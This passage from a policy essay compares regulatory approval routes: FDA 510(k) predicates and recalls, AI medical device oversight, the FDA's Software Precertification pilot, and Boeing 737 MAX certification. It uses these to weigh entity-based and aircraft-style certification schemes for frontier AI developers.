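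In May 2011, nine months after the worldwide recall, the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to carry out post-market studies (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, 2012). Ardaugh and colleagues argued that a clinical trial before clearance might have revealed the problem, since the registry detected it within a year of surgery.

### A recalled predicate as a warning

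The ASR is a single case, chosen because it went badly. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices that were cleared through the 510(k) route and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious category, for faults with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. Of the 127 devices whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Companies had also used 104 of the 156 devices as predicates for 265 later ones. Of those 104, 50 (48%) were predicates for at least one later device that had a Class I recall.

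These percentages are hard to interpret alone because every device in the sample had been recalled. Kadakia and colleagues therefore compared devices whose predicates had a Class I recall with matched controls, and found that the first group had 6.4 times the risk of a later Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Some of the extra risk may come from inherited flaws, and some from the difficulty of building certain types of device. Matching reduces the second effect but may not remove it. In either case, a Class I recall of a predicate is a strong warning sign for devices cleared because they resemble it.

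The law already bars companies from using a predicate that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to be adulterated or misbranded. This ban is narrow, since most recalls are voluntary and do not trigger it. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that the agency was legally bound to accept other eligible predicates (RAPS, *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers*, 2013). Joseph Ross, the Yale professor, told Medical Xpress (2023) that closing the loophole would take an act of Congress.

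A ban on all recalled predicates would probably go too far. If 2% of comparable devices have a Class I recall, then at 6.4 times the risk, about 13% of devices with a recalled predicate would have one. The harm-to-benefit ratio at which release breaks even would fall from 49 to about 7. The FDA would have good reason to ask for more evidence, but about 87% of these devices would still avoid a Class I recall. A ban would also make it harder to clear a corrected version of a recalled device, because the recalled device is its natural comparison. It would also miss some bad ancestors. The three old hips behind the ASR XL had gone out of use decades earlier, and the FDA's recall database only covers recalls classified since November 2002.

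The FDA has proposed advice on choosing predicates instead of a ban. In 2018 it considered publishing a list of devices that had relied on predicates more than ten years old, to push companies towards newer ones. It dropped the focus on age after public comments, because an old implant may have a long record of safe use, while old software may lack modern security. Its 2023 draft guidance recommends predicates that were cleared using well-established test methods, still perform safely, have no unresolved safety problems in their design or use, and have had no design-related recall. Under the draft, a company that can't find such a predicate should explain how its new device deals with the known faults of the one it uses.

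The FDA is right to single out design-related recalls, since a labelling error in the earlier device has little bearing on the new one. But the advice is not binding, and a company could comply by citing a different earlier device without changing the design of its own.

### Would full review be safer?

Defenders argue that the route matches the amount of evidence to the novelty of the device. In its 1986 memorandum *Premarket Notification Review Program*, FDA warned that judging equivalence too broadly would let devices with new risks reach patients without adequate control, while judging it too narrowly would make companies bear the cost of PMA unnecessarily and put new manufacturers of older types of device at a disadvantage. Since a start-up can cite an established rival's device as its predicate, the route helps newcomers in a way that relying on the developer's own record would not.

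The recall figures give the defenders some support. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28,556 devices and found that 97% of those recalled had come through 510(k), roughly the route's share of all devices. Over time, PMA devices were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of 510(k) devices, and at 7.3 times the rate for high-risk recalls. However, PMA devices are more dangerous, so their higher recall rate does not show that 510(k) review is better. The figures do show that clinical data before sale don't prevent serious recalls. Rita Redberg, who co-wrote the study of the ASR's ancestry, told UCSF (2013) that even PMA does not always involve randomised trials.

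Other figures suggest the opposite. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* cites an analysis of 20 large companies in which recalls amounted to 17.8% of 510(k) clearances but only 1.6% of PMA approvals. The PMA figure is probably low because the count of approvals includes changes to devices that already had approval. These must make up most of the 19,139 PMA approvals counted over 21 years, since companies submitted only 217 original PMA applications between 2003 and 2007, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*. Recall rates alone can't show which route is safer, because the two routes handle different kinds of device and the studies count them differently.

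### AI-enabled devices

The FDA has cleared 1,357 devices that use AI, 78% of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route. A novel device with no suitable predicate must instead use the De Novo route, in which the company has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

Many AI devices reached the market with little published clinical evidence. Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that companies had reported a clinical performance study for about half of the devices examined and stated that they had done none for another quarter. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials, and most used previously collected data.

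*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records as of November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

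A larger share of ordinary devices than of AI devices has been recalled. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found recalls for 11.4% of the devices outside plastic surgery that the FDA cleared under 510(k) between 2008 and 2023. But AI devices are newer on average, so they have had less time to fail.

A more recent study weakens the link between missing validation and recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled by August 2024. The rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% for those with no information either way. But the rate differed more by the physical form of the device, at 2.1% for standalone software and 12.1% for software built into equipment.

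After adjusting for this and other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated a one-year recall risk of 3.7% for a typical radiology device with a clinical study and 4.9% for one without. The credible intervals, about 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%, largely overlap. Missing validation is probably a warning sign, but the unadjusted comparison exaggerates its importance. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, since a device that nobody checks may keep making mistakes without being recalled.

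Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. Large companies may also sell more units and keep better records of complaints, which would reveal more faults. Whatever the reason, a company's size and standing did not predict fewer recalls, which is relevant to the FDA's attempt to certify software developers instead of their products.

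Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require prospective testing or issue clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirmatory data. The second proposal would make 510(k) clearance resemble the EU's conditional authorisation for drugs.

### Approving changes in advance

A company normally needs a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a burden for AI developers, who may want to retrain their software often. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 lets the FDA approve such changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

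The company submits the plan with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

Under such a plan, the FDA judges the test method in advance and the company applies it. This makes sense when the tests are good at finding faults, but a weak test would let through one flawed update after another. The law limits how far such a mistake can spread, because only the version the FDA originally cleared, without later updates, can serve as a predicate for another device.

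Generative AI makes it harder to describe changes in advance. Devices that use it may accept open-ended questions and give variable answers, and their behaviour can change with the underlying model, the prompts or the sources they search. Many rely on a model from another company, so the device maker may not know what has changed.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate AI medical devices, and invited comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). One idea is to assess a device somewhat as medical authorities assess doctors, by testing its knowledge, safe behaviour and communication, then confirming the results in realistic clinical conditions. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. The monitoring could include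 repeating the tests and having clinicians review samples of the device's output. In October the FDA listed guidance on generative AI among its priorities for the next 12 months, along with final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Closer monitoring protects patients only if companies and the FDA act on what it reveals. Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls of AI devices. At the end of their study, 108 were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

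## The FDA's attempt to certify software developers instead of products

Makers of medical hardware change their products every few months or years, but software developers may update theirs every few weeks. The FDA's device rules date from 1976 and are poorly suited to that pace. In July 2017 the agency began a pilot called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert, in which the FDA would first assess the developer and then ask for less evidence about each product, or none.

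The pilot covered software that does a medical job without being part of a hardware device. More than 100 companies applied, according to Applied Clinical Trials, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

### How an appraisal would work

The FDA described the scheme in a working model, *Software Precertification Program* (2019). The agency would look for excellence in five areas: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture", meaning that the company finds and learns from problems without waiting for complaints. Teams within a large company may work very differently, so each applicant would decide which business unit to put forward. Johnson & Johnson, for example, could have put forward a software team with no connection to DePuy, the subsidiary that made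 the ASR hip.

Appraisers would spend two to five days with the unit, talking to its clinical and technical staff, examining how it had developed a sample of its products, and reviewing its key performance indicators, the figures it used to manage its work. The company would choose these indicators itself and show how they matched the FDA's list of good practices. In one of the agency's examples, a company counts the bugs that return because of poor version control. In another, it compares positive and negative reactions to new features, which measures popularity better than safety.

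A company that passed would be certified at one of two levels. Level 1 was for companies with good methods but a limited track record, including those that had never sold a medical device. Level 2 also required a proven record of developing and maintaining products. Companies at either level could release the lowest-risk software without review. Level 2 companies could do the same with some moderate-risk software, for which Level 1 companies would need a shortened review. Companies at both levels would need a shortened review for new software that diagnoses or treats critical conditions, and for major changes to it.

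The shortened review left out documents that mainly show a company develops software in an orderly way, since the appraisers would already have checked that. Reviewers would still examine the product's clinical performance, hazards and security. The company would classify the product's risk itself and the FDA would check the classification, a limited version of the delegation that aviation regulators allow aircraft manufacturers.

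The FDA intended monitoring after release to make up for the lighter review. Companies would collect data on patients' health, on how people used the software, and on its accuracy, reliability and security, and would share summaries with the FDA. In one example, a company that sells software for finding disease in medical images notices that radiologists are rejecting more of the software's findings, traces the trend to a defect and corrects it. The FDA counts this in the company's favour. The agency might also accept a less certain clinical study before release if the company agreed to collect further data over two years, much like the post-market obligations attached to accelerated approval.

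Precertification would not be permanent. Repeated safety problems, a merger, a restructuring or a move into a new clinical field could each trigger another appraisal.

### Testing it against ordinary review

The FDA tested the scheme by reviewing products twice, once in the ordinary way and once using a mock package that combined an appraisal with a shortened review. According to the FDA's *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, the aim was to show that the new method produced information of the same quality. Only the ordinary review counted, so none of the nine companies gained any exemption.

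Some of the tests used applications that the FDA had already decided on. Others used new applications from volunteers, who had to be in good standing with the agency and already have a track record in software, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Program*. These choices made the tests easier to run, but they gave the agency little chance to learn whether its appraisals could distinguish good developers from bad ones.

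The FDA's interim report *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) described mixed results. Appraisals based on documents sent in advance seemed a workable alternative to visits of several days. But when reviewers worked without some of the usual software documents, the information they still needed to reach a comparable result varied from case to case. The FDA also found it harder to identify measures of whether products improved patients' health than measures of how well the products ran.

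The FDA said in its closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), that brief summaries of a company's appraisal raised more questions than they answered. It concluded that reviewers should receive either a bare statement that the company was precertified or a detailed report to study alongside the product. A reviewer given only the statement has to take the appraisal on trust, while one given the detailed report has to go through the appraisal again for each product, which uses up some of the time the scheme was meant to save.

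The FDA also had difficulty with measurement. It collected more than 250 overlapping measures from the appraisals, a workshop, public comments and published research. The measures overlapped because companies defined and calculated similar things differently. The agency had begun the appraisals without fixed criteria to avoid constraining the design too early, and the results were too general to support regulatory decisions.

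The FDA learned from the appraisals that data on how well a company's methods worked over time were more informative than its written procedures, and that information about those methods could apply to several products. But it could not yet identify even a group of low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It also found that appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk products. This was a serious setback for Level 2, under which some moderate-risk software would have skipped review altogether.

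The closing report gives no figures for how often the two methods reached the same decision, so outsiders can't judge how close the scheme came to working.

### Why the FDA asked for a new law

The FDA blamed much of the pilot's trouble on limits to its legal powers. A federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it collects the same information from ten or more people or companies, so the pilot had only nine participants. The agency also had to use the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with no suitable predicate, and few of the participants' products qualified.

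Another drawback of De Novo was that rules written for an appraised developer would have applied to companies that nobody had appraised. When the FDA authorises a new kind of device this way, it sets rules for that kind of device, called special controls. Any company can then seek 510(k) clearance by showing that its own device is equivalent, and the same rules apply to it. The FDA also could not require participants to provide more information than existing law demanded, so it depended on them to volunteer it.

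The FDA concluded that the scheme was not practical under existing law and that Congress would have to create a new regulatory route, which could exist alongside the old ones. The legal limits explain why the pilot was small, but not why appraisals of companies failed to replace product reviews. Even if a new law had brought in more companies and devices and made data compulsory, a visit to a company's offices would not have shown whether a particular app diagnoses correctly.

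Two participants later showed how quickly a developer's circumstances can change. Google completed its purchase of Fitbit in January 2021, which could have triggered a new appraisal. Pear Therapeutics, which sold prescription apps for addiction and insomnia, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, seven months after the pilot ended, and sold its products to other companies. Its failure was commercial and is not evidence that its apps were unsafe. But a scheme that relies on a developer to monitor its products after release needs a plan in case the developer closes, and the five principles did not cover a company's finances.

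### The objections

In October 2018, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the FDA to question a scheme that would certify developers "rather than the products themselves" (Warren's office, *Warren, Murray, Smith Press FDA on Oversight of Digital Health Devices*, 2018). MobiHealthNews reported that they asked about the scheme's legal basis and challenged the idea that any company should be able to apply.

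The FDA replied in June 2019 that precertification was critical to overseeing a rapidly changing field. The senators sent 18 more questions that October, according to MedTech Dive. They doubted that De Novo was an appropriate basis for the pilot and that data collected after release would be an effective safeguard. Fierce Healthcare reported that they accused the agency of working outside its statutory authority.

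The FDA addressed some of these concerns in its working model. Products from precertified companies would have to meet the same legal standard as any others, and the pilot would stay within existing powers, although the full scheme might need new powers. The senators were right that existing law could not support the full scheme, as the FDA concluded in 2022. The pilot's findings on clinical performance and cybersecurity also supported their broader worry that approving a developer is no substitute for checking its product.

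The FDA began from the premise that consistent, rigorous methods produce safe and effective software. The National Academies and Littlewood and Strigini had cautioned years earlier against taking this for granted. The FDA observed that the participants relied on measures associated with high-quality products, but to show that a good appraisal predicts safe products, it would have had to score many developers, good and bad, and follow their products for years.

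The recall data for AI devices are also a reason for caution, since publicly traded companies accounted for a disproportionately large share of the recalls. This doesn't refute Pre-Cert, which would have appraised a company's methods and not its size, but it shows the danger of assuming that an established company is safe.

### Regulating AI developers as entities

The idea of regulating the organisation has since reappeared in AI policy. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, argues that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses.

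Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to regulating by model starts with SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a rough proxy for how capable a model is. That month OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it has more computing power to work through a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill, although it beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to rules that apply only once a model shows dangerous abilities, since developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities.

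Rules on how AI is used have different weaknesses. Users can do little about a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training, and a rule covering every employer or bank that uses AI imposes costs on a huge number of organisations.

Under their alternative, a company would be regulated if, for example, it spent more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They estimate that five to ten US companies build advanced AI systems. They draw a comparison with banking, where a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug seldom becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. They also have in mind risks that do not belong to any one model, such as a spy stealing a valuable algorithm, an employee sabotaging safety systems, or two models being more dangerous together than apart.

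This approach also avoids one of the difficulties Carpenter and Ezell raise, which is deciding when a changed model counts as a new product. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in its systems, and also before any decision likely to make them much more powerful or risky. It would report in both cases whether or not it called the result a new model.

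Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few prominent firms. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers. They concede that their approach would then be inadequate on its own and that they don't have a very good answer for models behind the frontier.

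They think some form of public disclosure about the regulated companies' riskiest activities is warranted, but they leave open what else to require, up to supervision as strict as that of nuclear power plants. They do not suggest that a well-run developer should face fewer checks on its models. Unlike Pre-Cert, which would have reduced obligations for developers judged to be good, entity-based regulation would add obligations for large developers.

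### Which of the pilot's difficulties would return

There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could examine all of them, whereas the FDA had to draw lessons from nine volunteers. Common measures should also be easier to agree on, because these developers make similar products by similar methods, while the FDA's volunteers ranged from Samsung to Roche. A new statute could require the developers to provide information, and its rules would not apply to other companies as the FDA's special controls would have.

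But a small industry makes it harder to learn which measures matter. Suppose there are eight developers, two of them have a serious safety failure, and a regulator tracks 250 measures that are unrelated to safety. There are 28 possible pairs of developers, so each measure has a 1 in 28 chance of ranking those two worst, and about nine of the 250 would do so by luck. The regulator could not distinguish these from a measure that does predict failure without investigating how the failures happened or waiting for more.

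AI regulators are also likely to run into the FDA's problem with vague criteria. The FDA's early appraisals taught it how developers work but could not support decisions about products. Ball and Ramakrishnan think learning about the risks is arguably the main task of regulation for now, and open-ended reporting would serve that purpose. If the government later wanted to license developers or block a release, it would need to set its criteria in advance. The FDA concluded that it would have to do the same if appraisals became routine.

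The pilot's most discouraging result was the FDA's finding that reviews of the individual device were especially valuable when the device was novel. This would matter if a regulator went further than Ball and Ramakrishnan propose and let a developer's good standing shorten the review of its next model, because a frontier model is likely to be novel in the abilities that cause most concern. Inspecting the developer is better suited to risks outside any one model, such as theft and sabotage, which tests of the model would miss.

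## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification built on an earlier aircraft

The FDA found that appraising a developer could not replace reviewing its products. Aviation regulators have long let manufacturers' own staff do much of the checking and let a new version of an aircraft build on the approval of an older one. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did both when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

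### Inherited approval and delegated checks

A manufacturer needs a type certificate for an aircraft's design, and each aircraft built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate. A manufacturer with an approved design can ask the FAA to amend the type certificate to cover a new version, called a derivative. Under the changed product rule, the manufacturer must show that the parts it changes, and any others those changes affect, meet the safety standards in force when it applied. It can use an older standard if the change is not significant, or if meeting the latest one would add little to safety or be impractical. The FAA does not reassess unaffected parts. A derivative can therefore follow a long line of earlier versions, as a medical device can follow a chain of predicates, though the manufacturer has to meet some newer standards along the way.

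The FAA also delegates certification work to units inside companies through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. Each company employs its unit's members, but they act for the FAA when they decide whether a design meets a requirement.

US regulations also allow a provisional type certificate. The manufacturer of a large airliner can apply for one while the official flight tests are still under way. It must already hold a type certificate for another aircraft in the same category and must have flown a prototype of the new one for at least 100 hours. The certificate lasts 12 months. During that time the manufacturer can train crews, demonstrate the aircraft to buyers and test it in service conditions, but normally cannot carry paying passengers. The certificate thus requires a track record and still exposes few people to the aircraft. The MAX entered passenger service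 on an amended type certificate, which has no expiry date.

### Fifty years of derivatives

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft when, in 2010, Airbus launched a version of the A320 with more efficient engines. The following year American Airlines told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets, and Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites an industry analyst's estimate that this would cost about $3 billion, against about $10 billion for a new design.

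The 737 sits low on the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to rise, which could lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down.

Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous generation. In July 2012 the FAA judged the MAX a significant change to the product as a whole, so current standards would apply unless the agency granted an exception. After the crashes, the FAA described the design changes as "minor" on its website.

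One exception was for crew warnings. Most airliners designed since 1982 have a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. In an internal presentation in June 2012, Boeing staff acknowledged that the 737's alerts would not meet the latest standard and warned of "considerable program cost and schedule risk" if the company had to comply. They planned to argue that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and the FAA accepted the argument. The House committee's staff reported that some experts think a central system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two crashes.

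Boeing also argued that a familiar cockpit would avoid confusing pilots who already flew the 737. That is an advantage for those pilots, but not every MAX pilot had flown an earlier 737. Some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer in the second crash had gone straight to the MAX, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up this panel after the crashes, with members from the agency, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

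### How MCAS escaped reassessment

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a sensor on the side of the fuselage that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, and a version was already in use on a military tanker. During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and extended MCAS to low speeds by adding values to a table in the software. In a covering letter, the panel's chair wrote that MCAS had changed from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

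Boeing analysed the safety of revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which covered only high speeds. It added the low-speed values in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after revision C. Boeing saw no need for another analysis because it had decided that high speed was the critical case.

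The changed product rule did not require a review of the angle-of-attack sensors, because they were the same as on the previous 737 and nothing on the MAX had altered them. But MCAS acted on a reading from only one of the two sensors, so a fault in a previously accepted sensor could now cause MCAS to push the nose down. The panel recommended that regulators examine parts that can affect a changed system, in addition to parts affected by the change.

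Boeing's study of combined failures had a similar gap. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working while the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated this as catastrophic, so it did not revise the study after adding MCAS. A single-sensor failure was considered less severe, but it was much more likely, and with MCAS it could bring down the aircraft.

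The risk estimates also depended on how pilots would react. Following FAA guidance for test pilots, Boeing assumed that a pilot would notice a fault within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move only about 1.1 degrees before the pilot stopped it. Boeing also assumed that the crew would fully correct the stabiliser each time, so that repeated activations would be no worse than one. The panel found no studies that supported the reaction times in the guidance. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much slower reactions, even to events they were expecting.

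The panel also questioned a probability calculation. For one failure of MCAS that Boeing classed as hazardous, the highest permitted probability was one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. The system itself could then fail with a probability of up to

10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand.

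The panel believed the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests. The discount also did not protect against a false reading, which could activate MCAS in an ordinary climb, as it did in both crashes.

Boeing engineers did not see MCAS as "new or novel", partly because the tanker already had it. The panel thought the two versions differed enough that Boeing should have told the FAA's technical staff that MCAS was novel. Instead, Boeing described it piecemeal across several documents, many of them revisions of papers written for the previous 737. References to MCAS were also removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed was not fully aware of it.

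### Two crashes and a grounding

In October 2018 a mechanic for the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. An extra pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser's movement or how the crew had dealt with it.

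The next day, 29 October, another crew took off in the same aircraft without that information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a stabiliser that moves on its own, but it let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a false reading activated MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States on 13 March.

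The 737 MAX's design depended on every crew responding correctly within seconds, which left little margin for an ordinary mistake. Some observers instead blamed the airlines' maintenance and the skill of their pilots. There were faults in maintenance, but both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on the 737.

After the first crash, the FAA relied on the assumption that pilots could manage the fault if they followed the procedure, even though that assumption had failed in the crash. It could instead have treated the crash as strong evidence against the MAX, which had been in passenger service for only 17 months. The panel later recommended that the FAA review how it assesses risk and chooses temporary measures after a fatal accident.

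### Would a new type certificate have helped?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, but it faulted the rule for encouraging them to assess each change separately, without examining how the changes worked together. It also found that FAA guidance on when an aircraft needs a new certificate focused on large structural changes and ignored changes in software or in the pilots' role.

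A special committee set up by the US Department of Transportation asked a wide range of experts whether a new type certificate would have made the MAX safer. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, all of them said it would not. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect" in a letter to the Senate, arguing that an amended certificate had let Boeing avoid many newer standards.

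The engineer has the stronger argument on the warning system, because Boeing needed an exception to leave it out. A new certificate would also have made it harder to leave the old sensors out of the assessment. But the FAA might still not have learned how MCAS had changed, because that depended on what Boeing told the agency and how much the agency had delegated.

### Why regulators delegate

Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office also had to cover the 747, 767, 777 and 787. Without delegation, the FAA would have needed far more specialists, many of whom already work for manufacturers. Most aviation authorities delegate for the same reasons.

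The industry's safety record also counts in favour of delegation. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in 2019, the five-year average was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, and one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline in more than ten years. The US run ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, but the collision does not show a fault in aircraft certification.

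This record reflects the whole system, including pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation. It can't show how safe aviation would be with less delegation, and it is weak evidence about any particular manufacturer. Boeing's own record was more relevant. In January 2013 regulators grounded its new 787 after two battery incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reported in November 2014 that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions, that the company's delegated staff and the FAA had missed critical deficiencies, and that FAA oversight had been inadequate.

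The MAX was then more than two years from certification. The FAA had initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the project's certification plans to Boeing's unit, and it delegated more as the work went on. The agency had originally kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later handed these over too. The panel believed that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, the design would probably have been safer.

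The panel thought extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator supervised it properly, but it found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on members of the unit. Members with a concern had to try to settle it inside the company before going to FAA specialists. This weakens the case for delegation, because a regulator can keep the riskiest work for itself only if someone tells it which work that is.

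### Taking trust away and giving it back

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve the members of a manufacturer's ODA unit. The FAA also cannot delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond to them. The Act directed the FAA to work towards a changed product rule that considers the whole aircraft. It also barred the agency from certifying airliners without modern crew alerts after two years. Congress later relaxed this for versions of the MAX still awaiting approval, in return for other safety improvements.

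The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, and it had dropped its opposition to simulator training for MAX pilots. In 2019 the FAA had taken away Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and it did not return that right when the grounding ended. In 2022 it also took away this right for the 787 because of production problems. Boeing kept its ODA for other work. Airworthiness certificates concern the final check on each aircraft, whereas the MCAS failure was in assessing the design.

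In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA then capped production at 38 MAX jets a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026). At the time of the blowout, the FAA was issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX itself. Taking the final check away from Boeing had not stopped a badly assembled aircraft from reaching an airline, which suggests that inspectors were more useful earlier in production.

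The FAA used this argument when it began to return the authority. FAA (2025) announced that from 29 September 2025 Boeing and the agency would issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks, which would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. The FAA had also renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June 2025.

The FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternating weeks, so the agency could compare the results. It could not have done this if it had handed all the work back at once. After eight months, it had found similar production quality whether it or Boeing issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has again been able to issue them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, while the FAA continues its inspections and audits. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) described regaining regulators'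 trust as crucial to raising production.

The trial was good evidence that Boeing's final checks were no worse than the FAA's at catching common faults. It was weaker evidence about rare faults, which a short trial can easily miss. The evidence was also limited because Boeing knew when it was responsible for the checks. The trial did not test Boeing's judgement about new designs, because the decision did not concern the approval of aircraft types (Airways, 2026).

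### Aircraft-style approval for frontier AI

*Certified Safe* proposes a scheme based mainly on aircraft type certification. A developer planning to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation would have to start a certification project. Before training began, it would need the regulator's authorisation, for which it would supply details of the model, a timetable and estimates of how the model's abilities would grow. The regulator would also have to verify the agreed safety and security measures.

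During training, which would be monitored, the regulator and the developer would draw up a certification basis, the list of requirements the model must meet before release. The developer would plan experiments to test each requirement and run them after training. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would issue a deployment card setting out how the developer could legally deploy the model and what safety and security measures the developer must maintain afterwards.

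Under this scheme, a successor trained with enough computation would need its own certification project, however well its predecessor had performed. Modified models again raise Carpenter and Ezell's question of which changes make a new product, because a developer could alter a certified model without using enough computation to require another project. The regulator would then have to rely on the deployment card, which could list the changes that need new approval. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a computation threshold may become less reliable over time and that developers may use certified models in ways the card does not allow.

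The MAX shows that the size of a change is a poor test of whether it needs review. Boeing made MCAS much more dangerous by adding low-speed values to a table. An AI regulator would have to ask what a change lets the model do, and which older parts or assumptions it now depends on. That is difficult even in aviation, where regulators have had decades to write standards. *Certified Safe* accepts that a complete list of requirements for AI may be hard to write, and that tests can't yet show with confidence that a model meets them.

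## Newcomers and reputation in online markets

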